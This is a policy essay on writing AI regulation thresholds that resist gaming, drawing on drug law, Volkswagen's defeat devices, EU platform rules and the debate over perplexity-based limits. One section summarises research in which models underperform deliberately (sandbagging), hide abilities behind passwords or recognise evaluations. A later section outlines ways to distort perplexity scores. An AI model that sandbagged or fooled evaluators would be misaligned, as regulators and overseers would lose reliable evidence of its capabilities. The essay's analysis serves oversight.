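Whether functional definitions are harder to game depends largely on how often officials catch cheating. Suppose a duty costs a company $2 million a year. If the law defines the systems it covers by design purpose, the company can avoid the duty by spending $20,000 on a new manual. If the law defines them by a capability, removing that capability would lose the company $50 million in sales, so complying is cheaper. But the company might instead fake the test for $200,000 and risk a $30 million fine. If officials catch it with probability p, faking costs $200,000 + p × $30 million on average, which is less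 than the $2 million cost of complying whenever p is below 6%.

### Drugs defined by their effect

British drug law allows a comparison because Parliament has applied both a list and a functional definition to "legal highs". The older law bans listed substances and families of chemicals. Makers slightly altered molecules so that the list no longer covered them, and shops sold the products as plant food. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 instead covers anything capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it. Makers could escape that definition only by removing the effect customers pay for. A 2018 Home Office review found that shops had largely stopped selling these products openly, although dealers still sold them on the street.

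The new definition was so broad that Parliament had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Some sellers of nitrous oxide then argued that the gas was a medicine, and prosecutions collapsed in 2017 before the Court of Appeal rejected the argument later that year. Prosecutors also had to prove an effect on the brain, whereas previously a laboratory only had to identify a molecule. It became much harder to evade the law by redesigning a drug, as supporters of functional definitions would expect, but new disputes arose over exemptions and proof.

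### Volkswagen's defeat devices

Emission limits for cars are also functional, because they restrict what comes out of the exhaust and let the maker choose the engine and filter. Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official test by monitoring the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The test took place in a laboratory, where the wheels turn on rollers and nobody steers. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

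The argument that evasion reduces sales did not apply to Volkswagen, because it gave up nothing that its customers wanted. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments, and published their results in 2014. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. The scandal has cost it more than $30 billion. The prospect of such losses should have deterred the company if it had expected officials to catch it, but the fraud went undetected for years.

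The EU responded by adding on-road tests from 2017. US law already prohibited "defeat devices", meaning design features that weaken emission controls in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. That definition is also functional, so Volkswagen could not escape it by renaming the software. But it didn't help until somebody measured the cars outside the laboratory.

### Models that recognise a test

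A developer trying to stay below a capability threshold would cheat by making its model look weak, which researchers call sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general questions. The team also trained models to hide an ability until the user entered a password.

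*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that retraining a model on a few good worked examples was often enough to bring back a hidden ability. An inspector who is allowed to retrain the model therefore has a fair chance of finding such an ability, and a much better chance than one who may only ask it questions.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a model often suspected during testing that it was being evaluated. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily underperform. But a language model may detect a test without anyone having planned it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect emissions tests. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks an ability, though a high score is still good evidence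 that the model has it, unless the model had memorised the answers. This makes capability tests more reliable for showing that a law covers a model than for showing that the model is exempt.

### Measuring generality

A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre set out how officials could decide by measurement whether a model is "general-purpose". Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, started from psychologists' theories of human intelligence. They listed 14 abilities and reduced them to four domains:

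- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Testers would rate each question in a set of benchmarks by how much it demands of each ability. A long word problem in simple arithmetic demands a lot of comprehension and little reasoning, so failing it reveals more about a model's comprehension than its reasoning. The ratings would let testers estimate the level of difficulty a model can handle in each domain. They would then compare its results with human performance to decide whether it is competent, and combine the four results into a single score for generality.

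Burden and colleagues did not choose a threshold or a method of averaging, and both choices affect which developers could avoid the definition. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a model for legal work scores 0.9 in every domain. Its developer then trains it to refuse calculations, which lowers its quantitative score to 0.2.

| Method of averaging | Score before | Score after | General-purpose after the change? |
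|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.90 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.62 | Yes, barely |
| Harmonic mean | 0.90 | 0.48 | No |

Most lawyers would hardly miss a model's ability to do calculations. Giving up a capability is expensive only if customers pay for it, and a test of generality necessarily includes some capabilities that they don't pay for. The harmonic mean fits the meaning of "general" better because it penalises any serious weakness, but this also lets a developer leave the category by disabling one ability. The study's design criteria included a method that was easy to apply, hard to circumvent and relevant for about two years. This example suggests that officials may have to accept a less accurate measure of generality to get one that is harder to game.

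Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed a way to assess the "high-impact capabilities" that put a model in the AI Act's upper tier, with attention to companies that deliberately underperform. In the same collection, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) compared measuring how far a modified model's behaviour has changed with relying on a proxy, such as the computation used in fine-tuning. They found it hard to say how much behavioural change should make an altered model a new one. The Commission chose a proxy, the one-third rule. Its experts also proposed counting a model's users, a figure that most companies already track, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

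The studies represent their authors' opinions, not the Commission's. The Commission's own criterion is based on training compute and types of output, and a developer can check it in minutes.

### Limits based on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that developers compare how well their models predict text, a measure that needs no list of abilities. He argues that the intelligence of current models comes mostly from training them to predict a very large body of text. He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on this and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called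 for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up. The limits would be a voluntary standard, but they would still need a scope definition that competitors could not easily evade.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. The model processes the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln(q), where q is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. If it assigned the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about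 2.

Companies divide text into tokens differently, so comparing their models' average loss per token is misleading. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total loss of 1,170. If another company's model predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 1,700 tokens, its average loss is 1,170 ÷ 1,700, or 0.69. That would put it inside Pachocki's window although it is no better at prediction. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would constrain Anthropic sooner. OpenAI researchers replied that adjusting for this is not hard. They are probably right, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the difference in this example, and *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes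 another way to convert scores to a common baseline.

Deliberate gaming is a bigger problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur in the text. A less obvious method would be to make the model give a probability of one in a million to a token that makes up 1% of the text, which would add about 0.13 to the average loss. The model would look much worse at prediction but could do almost everything it did before.

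A score can mislead even when nobody has gamed it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that perplexity will not always favour the more accurate of two models. Suppose a model answers nine out of ten questions correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 each time, but on the tenth gives it only 0.001. Its average loss is 0.79. Another model answers only seven correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 0.7 on those and 0.4 on the other three. Its average loss is 0.52, which is better, because perplexity penalises confident mistakes severely.

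### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki. He welcomed the data and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He objected mainly that developers measure it after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text, but before reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reproduces Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

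| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. OpenAI's data support him. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the data show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted most of the progress between the two models.

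Kaplan also thinks that developers could very easily make the loss figure worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That shift could make AI less safe. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work within the companies to check the numbers.

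His first objection rules out a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose one. He had listed advances outside pretraining among the measure's weaknesses and wanted to combine it with others. Kaplan's alternative, a capability score taken after training, includes the gains that perplexity misses, but it depends on benchmarks, which a developer can train a model to fail. Davidmanheim considers the perplexity of a pretrained model harder to game than most plausible measures, though still easy to sabotage. Using both measures would help, because a developer would have to fake two results that auditors could compare.

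Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, mainly because a flawed standard would give developers something to amend. They expect that a reasonable third party would notice egregious gaming, but note that Pachocki does not name a third party. They also warn that companies could keep finding better training methods during a slowdown and then use them all at once when it ended.

### The six kinds compared

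The table rates the six kinds of definition by how hard they are for a company to evade, how hard they are for an official to verify, how quickly they go out of date and which errors they tend to produce.

| Kind | Cost to evade | Cost to verify | Ageing | Over-inclusion | Under-inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Low if another method works as well | Medium; needs development records | Fast | High if the list includes common statistics | High when new methods appear |
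| Design purpose | Very low; rewrite the documents | High; intent is hard to prove | Slow | Low | High |
| Capability | High if customers pay for it and tests are sound; otherwise low | High; needs expert testing | Slow for a specific ability, fast for a fixed "frontier" level | High as ordinary products improve | Low, unless a model hides the ability |
| Numerical proxy | Varies; fairly low for training compute | Low if records are honest | Fast | Grows if the number becomes easy to reach | Grows if the number stops tracking the risk |
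| Use or effect | High; the company must change what it does | Medium to high; needs users' records | Slow | High without exemptions for trivial uses | High for harm before release |
| Type of company | High for large firms | Low; accounts show size | Slow | Covers large firms' harmless projects | Misses small, capable developers |

The evidence for these ratings is uneven. Cases such as Tesla's driver assistance and the packets of plant food support the claim that definitions based on a label or a design purpose are easy to evade. Efficiency measurements support the claim that training compute quickly becomes outdated as a measure. The claim that capability definitions are hard to evade rests mostly on argument and on the analogy with drugs, because no regulator has yet enforced an AI law through a full capability test. The Volkswagen case is strong evidence that companies will cheat on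 tests, and the sandbagging experiments are evidence that AI developers could, but neither is evidence that an AI developer has done so to avoid a law.

Schuett rated capability definitions highly for flexibility, and he is probably right about narrow abilities such as handling objects. But if lawmakers define the frontier by a fixed capability score, that score will quickly become outdated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it measured as over the previous two.

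### Three hard cases

Suppose that a start-up trains a small model on the answers of a much larger one and sells it as an office assistant. Suppose also that an employer uses a hiring tool with a reviewer who confirms each rejection in nine seconds, and that an army buys an armed drone that an operator flies by remote control, but whose software has an autonomous mode that is switched off.

| Kind of definition | Distilled model | Hiring tool | Armed drone |
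|---|---|---|---|
| Technique: uses machine learning | In | In if it learned from data | In if it learned to recognise targets |
| Design purpose: what the maker's documents state | Out; "office assistant" | Out; "supports recruiters" | Out; "remotely operated" |
| Capability: what it can do | In if testers bring the ability out | In; it can reject people by itself | In if a mode that is off counts |
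| Numerical proxy: above a set figure | Out; too little compute | Out if the score officially counts for less than half | Depends on the figure |
| Use or effect: what happens in practice | In once many people use it | In; the score determines who is rejected | Out until someone switches the mode on |
| Type of company: above a set size | Out | In if the employer is large | In if the maker is large |

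Only definitions by capability or technique could cover all three cases, and a technique definition would also cover spam filters. But a capability definition is not the best choice for every case. The hiring tool can reject people by itself even when a conscientious recruiter checks every application, so a capability definition covers good and bad employers alike. New York City's Local Law 144 would miss a bad employer whose reviewer nominally considered other criteria. A definition by effect is better for hiring because an inspector can examine past decisions and see whether the tool's scores determined them. For the drone, a definition by effect comes too late, since the evidence would be an attack. Lawmakers should define systems by capability when the duty has to apply before anyone uses them, and by effect when officials can wait for records.

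The words "is capable of" in the Geneva text leave unclear whether a disabled capability, such as the drone's, counts. The US legal definition of a machine gun covers a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger", and also one that someone can "readily" restore to do so. A similar clause would cover an autonomous mode that the crew can switch on. It would need to limit how much modification counts, for example to a day's work with no new hardware, because a large enough software update could make almost any armed drone with a camera autonomous.

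The same statute shows that a functional definition can fail if it names the wrong function. Congress defined a machine gun by what happens at the trigger, although the danger came from the rate of fire. A bump stock uses a rifle's recoil to bump the trigger repeatedly against the shooter's finger, so the rifle fires almost as fast as a machine gun. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun, because the trigger functions separately for each shot.

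### Numbers that officials can correct

Lawmakers can set a crude numerical threshold and add ways to correct its mistakes. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, is a good test because it uses several such corrections. The Act presumes that a service is important if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU and a large enough owner. Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, one each for phones, tablets and computers, and that only one was big enough. The Commission rejected this in September 2023. The following February it accepted arguments from Apple and Microsoft that four other services, including iMessage and Bing, did not belong on the list of regulated services. In April 2024 it added the iPad's operating system, which had not met the thresholds.

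Within eight months, officials had rejected an artificial split, released four services that met the numerical thresholds but should not have been covered, and added one that fell below them but should have been. This is evidence that a presumption, a right of rebuttal and a power to designate can work together. However, counting users is easier than measuring capabilities. The AI Act has the same three parts, but it lets a company rebut the presumption with benchmark results showing that its model falls short of the leading ones. Testers have most reason to distrust such low scores. The Commission could reasonably give them weight only if independent testers had been free to retrain the model.

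The power to designate would help with the distilled model, provided officials know it exists. They would learn about many such models if developers had to submit a short notification at a much lower compute threshold, which would put little burden on developers.

Anti-avoidance clauses target companies that split or rearrange a product to escape regulation. The Digital Markets Act prohibits dividing a service to get below its thresholds, and an AI law could add together the compute of models that a company trained separately for no technical reason. Such clauses give companies less certainty, because someone has to judge what counts as a good reason. They also don't cover a developer that distils a model only to save money. If the concern is the distilled model's capability, the law has to cover distillation whatever the motive.

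Scheduled revision works only if it happens fast enough. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as a supercomputer because it exceeded the performance limit in US export rules. The government had already announced a higher limit, but a waiting period that Congress imposed delayed it until the next year. Lawmakers could shorten such delays by letting a new limit take effect automatically unless the legislature objects, though this would give more power to whoever proposes the limit.

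### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating developers instead of models, which would avoid much of the difficulty. The law would apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as very high yearly spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks arise from how a company operates across all its models, including how it protects them from theft and uses them internally. Distilling a model, splitting a training run or making algorithms more efficient would not take a company below the spending threshold unless it also spent much less.

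A threshold based on a company's spending is better than a compute threshold for duties such as protecting whistleblowers or keeping a safety framework. It is worse for deciding which models a company must test, since a large company also trains many harmless ones. Lawmakers could use spending to decide which companies must have a safety programme, and a capability test to decide which models need the strictest safeguards. Companies would then gain less from cheating on the test, because a company that faked a low score would still have to keep records and admit inspectors.

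Companies could still try to game the spending figure by reclassifying research as ordinary operations or moving it to a partner. Lawmakers could discourage reclassification by requiring the figure to match the company's claims for research tax credits, so that under-reporting would cost it money. They can counter moves to a partner by counting affiliates' spending, as California does with revenue.

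The start-up with the distilled model would remain outside the law, however capable its product. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach depends on the most dangerous capabilities appearing first in companies that spend a great deal. That has been true so far, but copying an existing capability is much cheaper than discovering it. A company-based law therefore needs to let officials designate small developers, and officials would have to use a capability test to decide which ones.
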